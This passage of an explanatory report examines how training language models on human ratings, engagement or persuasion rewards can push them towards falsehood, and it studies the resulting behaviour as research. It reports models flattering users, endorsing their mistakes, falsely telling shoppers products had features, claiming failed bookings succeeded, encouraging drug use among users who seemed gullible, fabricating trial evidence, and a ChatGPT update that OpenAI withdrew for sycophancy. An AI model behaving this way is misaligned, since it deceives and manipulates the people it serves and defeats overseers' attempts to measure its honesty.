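| Does anyone ask about accuracy? | No | Usually not | No, only which answer is better | Often, in the instructions |
| Time and checking | Seconds, little checking | Little checking | As much as the voter likes | Minutes, sometimes with a web search |
| The alternative | Scrolling on | Not rating | The other answer | The other answer |

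The row on time and checking is an inference from how each setting works, and the others describe common practice, which varies between companies.

People who share news can look well informed or gullible to their audience, which gives them one motive to favor striking claims and another to avoid dubious ones. People who rate an AI's answers in private lack both motives, and it is hard to say which loss matters more.

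Asking people about accuracy should make them favour true content, as it did in the headline experiments. Instructions that mention truthfulness work like an accuracy prompt before every decision, so paid raters should penalise falsehood more than sharers do. But a careful reader could often recognise the false headlines in those experiments. People mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and even a rater who cares a great deal about accuracy may be unable to spot an error.

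A comparison also avoids the problem of unrecorded exposure, because the rater has seen both answers. But a rater who must choose between two false answers has to reward one of them.

### Nobody seems to have measured novelty in factual answers

Two answers to a question about back pain have almost the same mix of topics, so neither is more novel by the 2018 study's measure. One could still make more surprising claims, for example by recommending a little-known root instead of exercise. Nobody seems to have tested whether raters prefer the more surprising of two factual answers, and the closest evidence comes from fiction and recommendations.

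In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 professional writers make 8,618 judgements of phrases in short passages of fiction by people and language models. Phrases counted as creative if they made sense, fitted the passage and seemed novel. Those with rarer word sequences were more likely to qualify, but about 91% of the rarest quarter did not. On a separate set of texts, the odds ratio linking novelty to preference was 1.88 for expert writers (p = 0.014) and 1.24 for crowd raters (p = 0.054). Expert writers therefore seem to like novelty in fiction, where there are no facts to get wrong, but the evidence is weaker for crowd raters, who most resemble ordinary users.

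Evidence on recommendations, by contrast, suggests that raters prefer familiar options. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven collections of human preferences. They trained a program to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. In Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about values and everyday choices, suggesting off-the-beaten-path options lowered that chance by 7 percentage points. This is only a loose proxy for novelty, since somebody planning a first trip to Rome may just want to see the Colosseum.

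People who write stories with a language model seem to build on its surprising contributions. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) scored each turn for novelty (how surprising it was given what came before) and for resonance (its novelty minus how quickly the story moved away from it). Each extra unit of novelty was associated with 0.94 more units of resonance for people's turns and 0.84 for the model's. These slopes are less impressive than they look because novelty is part of resonance, so the slope would be exactly 1 even if novelty had no relation to how quickly the story moved on. The result also concerns what the writers built on, which may differ from what they would have rated highly.

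Researchers could measure surprise in factual answers with existing tools. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) feeds a story to a language model one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and averages −ln(probability) over the tokens. The one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token when the model saw it without the writing prompt, but placing the prompt in front of each story removes this penalty on short texts. The judges in that paper are language models, not people. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) instead measures the distance in meaning between an answer and the model's training data. One person compared pairs of correct answers to 149 questions and agreed with the measure about which was more novel in 83% of cases, but did not judge which was better.

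### Length and cheerfulness win votes

Far better evidence exists on style. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, wanted to know how much of a model's ranking came from the look of its answers. Its ranking used the same formula as a reward model, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style:

ln(odds that A beats B) = A's strength − B's strength + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

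LMSYS calculated each style difference by dividing the gap between the two answers by their total. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. LMSYS then normalised the differences and estimated the coefficients from votes.

In LMSYS's analysis, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, an answer one normalised unit longer would win about 56% of the time. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. Some of the length coefficient may reflect quality, because a long answer may win by showing its reasoning.

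*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the analysis to emojis and tone. A language model sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic and cheerful). The table shows how often replies in each tone beat neutral ones.

| Tone of the answer | Wins against a neutral answer |
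|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% |
| Positive | 59% |
| Very negative | 54% |
| Negative | 36% |

Chen and colleagues think very negative answers did well because some users want them, for example when they ask the chatbot to "roast" them. In the regression that also controlled for formatting and length, the coefficient for length (0.238) was about eight times that for a very positive tone (0.029), so a positive tone matters much less than the win rates suggest. The results are observational and come from models that have since been replaced, and nobody checked whether the answers were true.

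In the social media data, anger was the emotion most consistently associated with wider spread of false news. Here, raters preferred neutral answers to mildly negative ones nearly two times out of three. This doesn't show that raters dislike anger in general, because the anger in widely shared posts is usually aimed at somebody else, whereas the tone labels include dismissiveness towards the user. A chatbot that denounced a politician the user already disliked might win votes. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, which was based on what people said they wanted, kept most of the hostility towards readers' opponents, so asking people what they want doesn't necessarily remove it. Applying that result to chatbots is an inference from tweets, which we can't test with the tone data.

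The preference for emotion also depends on who is judging. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped an answer on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a collection made by paid annotators. Chatbot Arena voters liked an informal tone, but it counted against an answer more than any other feature in PRISM, which covers contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. PRISM's annotators preferred a neutral, formal tone by 9 points. In Community Alignment, optimism without criticism gained 12 points, while Reddit users preferred a critical stance that stressed harmful consequences.

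One explanation is that people reward entertainment when they are amusing themselves but not when they are paid to judge. If so, a thumbs-up in a chatbot would be more like a social media like than a paid comparison would. This too is an inference, because the collections differ in their questions and answers as well as their judges.

*HumT DumT* (2025) found that preferred answers were about 4% less human-like in tone than rejected ones across several datasets, though for greetings the preferred answers were 3% more human-like. Raters can prefer a cheerful answer even if it doesn't sound like a friend. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, found that raters' tastes differ mainly in style, such as tone, verbosity and formatting.

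Some developers replace human raters with language models, and the results for people may not apply to these models. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven model judges with Chatbot Arena's voters. Before correction for the number of tests, all seven differed significantly from the voters in how they treated length, creativity or engagement, bold text and sentiment.

### Confidence and agreement

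Raters may reward a false answer because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed models to answer more or less assertively and asked annotators to mark errors. The annotators marked too few factual errors in the assertive answers because they trusted those answers more. They did so even though their task was to look for errors, which people giving a thumbs-up aren't asked to do.

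A preference for confident answers would do little harm if models sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive an answer sounded and an internal measure of the model's certainty. True answers often need qualifications that false ones can omit, so raters who prefer confident answers may reward false ones without meaning to.

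Raters' preference for confident answers also varied between datasets. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, and definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, however, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points. Raters may see confidence as competence in an answer about fixing a tap but as bias in one about abortion. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their estimates don't show what raters do when one answer is plainly wrong.

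Agreement is the closest parallel between rating answers and sharing news. Goebel and colleagues found that people passed on evidence that fitted their beliefs, and a rater may likewise prefer an answer that confirms hers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's views even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) tested whether reward models favour it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models.

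For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models' average score was higher for endorsing the user's mistake than for correcting it. For the rest, correcting it scored at least as well.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. An agreeable answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's mistaken belief. Or the rater may share the belief and think the agreeable answer is right. If the second reason matters, people who rate answers to their own questions should reward agreement more than independent raters do, though this is a conjecture. If it is correct, thumbs-up ratings and Chatbot Arena votes would favor agreement more than comparisons by people who did not write the question.

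### How a small edge grows in training

Raters' preferences for tone or agreement are often modest, but a training algorithm can make much more of them, depending on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a single request, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The ideal result is the π that maximises:

average reward − β × K–L divergence of π from π₀

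The K–L divergence, which measured novelty on Twitter, here measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. This means that r(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)), where r(y) is the reward, must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues use the same result, but their β is the inverse of this one.)

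Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers to a request are false, and every false answer earns 0.2 more reward than every true one. With β = 0.1, the false answers have a total weight of 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and the true ones 0.9, so the share of false answers rises to 0.74 ÷ 1.64 = 45%. The table also shows the result if true answers earn 0.2 more.

| Penalty strength β | False share if falsehood earns 0.2 more | False share if truth earns 0.2 more |
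|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.2% |

These numbers are illustrative. A lead of 0.2 means that raters choose the false answer over the true one 55% of the time, a difference few people would notice in a sample of votes. Training multiplies the odds of a false answer by (55 ÷ 45)^(1/β), so β = 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power. If raters instead lean slightly towards the truth, training makes the model far more truthful. In both cases, a smaller β makes the shift larger.

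Chatbot Arena's figures for tone give a more realistic case. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.56. If a reward model learned that lead exactly, and 10% of the starting model's answers were very positive with the rest neutral, then with β = 0.1 about 97% of the trained model's answers would be very positive. This overstates the effect of tone, since part of the 64% probably comes from length or from stronger models being more cheerful.

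The sign of the average edge can also mislead, because the formula gives the highest-scoring answers far more weight than ordinary ones. Suppose all true answers score 0, and 95% of false answers score −0.2 because raters notice that something is wrong. The remaining 5% are convincing and striking, and score 0.5. False answers then score 0.165 lower on average. With β = 1, training lowers the false share from 10% to 8.7%. With β = 0.1, it raises the share to about 46%, because the few convincing false answers get so much more weight than the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. Invented news has a similar advantage, since only the most striking of many made-up stories needs to succeed.

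Shapira and colleagues also tested the role of the sign without retraining a model. For each question, they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made sycophancy more common where agreement scored higher on average than correction, and less common where correction scored higher.

The effect of amplification also depends on how often the starting model gives false answers. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, an edge of 0.2 at β = 0.1 would raise that to just 0.7%. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where the model is unsure. Real training only approaches the ideal the formula describes, since developers stop early and reward models make mistakes. Raters probably favor true answers when they can see the errors in false ones. When they can't, confidence, agreement and length may decide their choice, and the evidence from votes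 doesn't show whether those favor true or false answers overall.

### Where the comparison with a news outlet fails

A model in training adapts to its raters, much as a news outlet adjusts its stories to what engages its readers. Developers also adapt to raters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of two million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models, argues that the site's policies favoured a few companies and made it easier for them to tune models to the leaderboard without improving them in general.

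Raters resemble the readers in Stewart and colleagues' model only to a limited extent, because the outlet in that model gained by timing its false stories to its readers' interest. A rater who compares two answers sees both at once, so changes in her interest cannot favour either. Training also rewards the AI directly for what raters prefer, so it pushes the AI towards truth if raters can recognise the truth and consistently prefer it.

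The comparison with news sharing is closer when developers train on clicks, time spent or voluntary thumbs-up ratings. Users choose which answers to rate, and their choice can depend on their mood, the subject and what the chatbot told them earlier. A chatbot that adjusted to each user's past reactions would be closer still, because it could answer the same question differently depending on how she had responded last time. In the usual procedure, the raters may be quite unlike the users, and a taste shared by a few hundred paid raters can shape the answers given to millions of people who never expressed it.

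## What happened when language models were trained on engagement or approval?

Training usually raised the score it targeted, and in most of the experiments the models also made more false or misleading claims. False claims rose by more than 50 percentage points when an assistant was rewarded for satisfying shoppers who couldn't check its answers, but by a fraction of a point when models competed to write the more appealing sales pitch. Most of these results come from small models and simulated raters. The best-documented case outside a laboratory is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

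### Simulated customers, voters and users

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source product description, biography or article.

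The language model GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 characters, some of them fictional, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a text, wrote down its thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most characters preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to write more like the winner. In the method they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each character had thought:

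loss = −ln P(winning text) − sum over the 20 characters of ln P(that character's thoughts)

Training minimizes the loss, and its first term alone is rejection fine-tuning. The table shows text feedback results on 1,024 new items per task. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Fault counted | Before training | After training |
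|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

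The faults became more common in five of the six cases and less common in the sixth. El and Zou's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more alarming than the absolute changes. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. Similarly, the election figures pair one model's gain with the other model's faults.

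Here a text counted as "disinformation" only if another language model, GPT-4o, found a number in it that its source did not contain. For example, a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave 80 deaths where the article had reported at least 78. The check would not have caught an invented quotation or a false accusation.

In two of the six cases, the faults in the table can't have produced most of the gain. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches were flagged. If all of those had won their comparisons and the rest had won half the time, the win rate would have been 51.3%, not 55.9%. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives 52.4%, compared with an actual 57.5%. This assumes that GPT-4o caught most of the misleading texts, which El and Zou checked by hand on only 20 examples per fault. If it did, the models won in these two cases mainly by changing something else, perhaps their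 style. In the other four cases, the flagged texts could account for up to two thirds of the gain in Llama's campaign statements and all of it in the remaining three, but only if nearly all of them won their comparisons.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still increased, but invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average. In social media posts, invented numbers rose substantially in one of the four combinations of model and method and fell in the other three.

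El and Zou tested whether the gains would carry over to people by showing pairs of product descriptions to 38 volunteers who had passed attention checks. The volunteers preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated 55.9%. The p-value of 0.00016 is too small because El and Zou treated choices by the same person as independent, but the close match is still good evidence for the simulation. The test covered only one model, one method and one task, and it checked only the gain in appeal. El and Zou suggest that training on real people might produce less falsehood, since people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts.

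### Shoppers who cannot check the answer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the experiment, an assistant helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8B, claimed that the product had the feature.

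| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the trained model's answers getting the top rating, 48% more than before. Training multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 16 in the last row and the odds of an unfounded claim by about 21 in the middle row. A steady preference among raters can have an effect this large because the formula for training is exponential.

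The task may explain why the effect was so much greater than in the sales pitches. An honest "no" will disappoint a shopper who wants 5G, so truth and satisfaction conflict directly, whereas a pitch can become livelier without becoming false.

The model might have lost track of the facts, or it might have kept track of them and stopped reporting them. To distinguish these, Liang and colleagues put each fact to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated:

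index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

The index is close to 0 when the model claims a feature only if it gives that feature a high probability, because its claims then correlate strongly with its beliefs. The index is close to 1 when the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers concluded that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it knew, though it had lost little of that knowledge.

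Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, or using true statements to mislead, such as quoting a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its risks. In a regression that included three other kinds of misleading language, paltering lowered the value of the shopper's eventual purchase by 0.49 units before training and 0.89 after. Ratings rose with training, but this common way of misleading shoppers did them more harm.

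Misleading language also increased on two other sets of questions, one on general advice and one on politics, but only by about 4% to 10%. These figures are less reliable than the counts of false product claims because they depend on a language model's labels for categories such as "empty rhetoric". When Liang and colleagues asked people to apply the same categories, those people hardly agreed with one another.

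### Users whose approval is easy to win

Companies have good reason to train on their own users' reactions, because the data are free. Chatbot developers were already doing this in 2023, when Irvine and colleagues described tuning chatbots for longer conversations. Conversation length is as ambiguous a signal as session length on a feed.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Collecting ratings from real people would have been expensive, and unethical because the model might harm them. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest version of the model, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

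Some users talked to the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, as they might to a therapist. Some wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see this. Some asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, and others asked about politics. The original model had safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views.

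In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond that way and gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful behaviour of this 2% and gave the others sensible advice.

A large majority of sensible users doesn't protect the rest. Suppose 98 users give +1 for sound advice and −1 for encouragement, and 2 users do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice scores 96, while a model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards scores 100. Training will lead the model to treat the groups differently if the users' messages contain enough clues to distinguish them.

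Such a chatbot benefits from treating people differently, like the news outlets in Stewart and colleagues' model. Williams and colleagues point out that a language model trained on ordinary paid ratings has less opportunity to do this, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

Harm of this kind would also be hard to notice. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. But the researchers designed the simulated users' behavior, so the experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. Only the booking task involved a plainly false statement; the others measured bad advice and agreement.

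### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April began to withdraw it. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

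That could happen even if the main signal stayed the same. In a hypothetical case, an agreeable but wrong answer might score 0.3 lower than a correct one on the main signal but 0.6 higher on users' ratings.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Advantage of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.24 + 0.12 = −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.18 + 0.24 = +0.06 |

A modest change in the weights turns a penalty into a reward, and training then pushes the model the other way.

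OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It had added users' approval to the training and then relied on it to judge the result, so a fault that users liked could get through both training and testing.

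Unlike the experiments, this case involves real users of a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things in the same update, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the ratings, or any count of false answers. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

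### Training to change people's minds

Training a model to persuade differs from training it for approval because the reward depends on whether the listener's belief changed, not on whether she enjoyed the conversation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a test from the records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and another the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any other evidence it presented as a fabrication. It had three turns, and its reward was the juror's final probability of convicting minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

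Training raised the average shift in a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, from 37 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and from 49 to 86 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, out of a possible 90. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient.

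Honest arguments would also have persuaded the juror. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials for 42 persuasive strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned, and calculated how strongly each was associated with the juror's final belief after allowing for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and pressing the juror to change her belief had some of the strongest associations, but so did logical appeals. The reward did not depend on whether the model persuaded her honestly, and training favoured whichever strategies the model found easily.

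Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. When the researchers asked the models whether invented claims from the transcripts were true of the case, the models accepted more of the false ones as training went on. They also made more errors when they were questioned in the middle of their argument. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, the model's beliefs stayed mostly intact and only its claims changed, so training on a flawed signal can apparently damage either a model's beliefs or its claims.

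The juror was a language model, which may be easier to persuade than a person. The best evidence on people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model that tried to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a statement on the issue before and after the conversation.

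The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At every turn, a chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for open models. The smallest open model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. For commercial models, which already had extensive training, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

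Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims from the conversations. When training methods or instructions made a model more persuasive, its claims were systematically less accurate. This is the clearest result with human listeners. The chatbots were arguing for assigned positions, so the result concerns deliberate persuasion and may not apply to a chatbot trained to please.

The most persuasive strategy tested was to fill the conversation with facts. Across the different instructions given to the chatbots, each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Choosing replies with the reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation. If the same rate applies there, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points of that gain, so most of it must have come from which claims the chatbots made or how they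 put them.

### Did the answers become more novel or more emotional?

These experiments mostly counted falsehoods or other misleading or harmful behaviour. None measured novelty as Vosoughi and colleagues did, by comparing a text with what the reader had seen before.

The most direct evidence on emotion is El and Zou's count of populist language in campaign statements, such as "take back" or "the system is broken". After training with text feedback, the share of statements containing such language rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama, and it rose with both kinds of simulated audience. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model described the candidate as standing up to the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. That resembles the hostility towards opponents that spread well on Twitter, but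 populist wording is only a rough sign of anger. OpenAI said that its update fuelled users' anger but did not report how often.

The persuasion experiments suggest that conversations work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their chatbots one of eight strategies. Telling them to provide facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and swaps personal experiences.

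A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), had similar results. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for both human and AI persuaders. When the researchers restricted the AI, people rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but did not rate it as less empathetic or enjoyable.

The successful instruction emphasised new information, so novelty could be part of its appeal. But counting the facts doesn't measure how many were new to the listener. A person might give in because she had never heard the facts before, or because there were too many to answer. In the second case, a chatbot that invents facts would have an advantage, because it can always produce more.

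### What the remedies achieved and what they cost

El and Zou told their models to be truthful throughout their experiments, but this did not work. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor model definitions of every acceptable and unacceptable strategy. Before training, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Some versions also learned first from examples of honest persuasion, which reduced misaligned strategies by 16% to 45%. Both improvements faded as training for persuasion continued. The models listed the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments.

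Next, Wei and colleagues changed the reward itself:

reward = shift in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

They kept the small bonus for format. Using three misaligned strategies carries a penalty of 0.9, which cancels the largest shift possible with a stubborn juror. The table lists results for Qwen3-4B first, then Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Misaligned strategies per trial | Shift in the juror's belief |
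|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | Up by more than 25% for both | Up by about 76% and 132% |
| With the penalty | Down by 56.7% and 55.3% | Up by 27.3% and 26.0% |
| With the penalty, after honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Down by 72.1% and 60.5% | Up by 31.0% and 48.5% |

The penalty worked, but it removed most of the gain in persuasiveness. The comparison is rough because the penalised models also had the strategy definitions and twice as many training steps. Good examples from a stronger model restored some of the lost persuasiveness. Coercion fell more than distortion, so falsehood was harder to remove.

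Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence, because training for persuasion had weakened that ability. The models became almost perfect at it but used misaligned strategies about as often as before, since recognising a false claim gave them no incentive to leave it out.

Williams and colleagues had no more success when they added safety examples to their therapy chatbot's training data. Harmful behaviour hardly declined even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, though, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

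They also had a second language model veto harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This drew fewer complaints and was harder for the veto model to catch. Filtering of this kind can therefore lead a chatbot to replace a lie that users would soon discover with a nudge they might never notice.

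Liang and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step before answering made paltering and empty rhetoric more common. For GPT-4o-mini, paltering increased by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%.

The largest reported success came from rewarding honesty directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth after each reply. If a house has no garage, and the seller's answer raises the buyer's estimate that it has one from 50% to 90%, the answer counts as deceptive, whether the seller lied or only hinted. The researchers added a penalty for deception to the reward for whole conversations and reported 77.6% less deception than in other models trained to follow instructions.

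Both this reward and Wei and colleagues' penalty depend on a list of true facts, such as the features of a house or the evidence in a trial. No such list exists for most questions people ask a chatbot, so a developer would need fact-checkers or another model to supply the facts.

OpenAI first changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, then restored the previous version of GPT-4o over about 24 hours. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also promised to hold back an update over concerns about the model's behaviour even when trials with users went well, so it will sometimes have to withhold a model that its users prefer.
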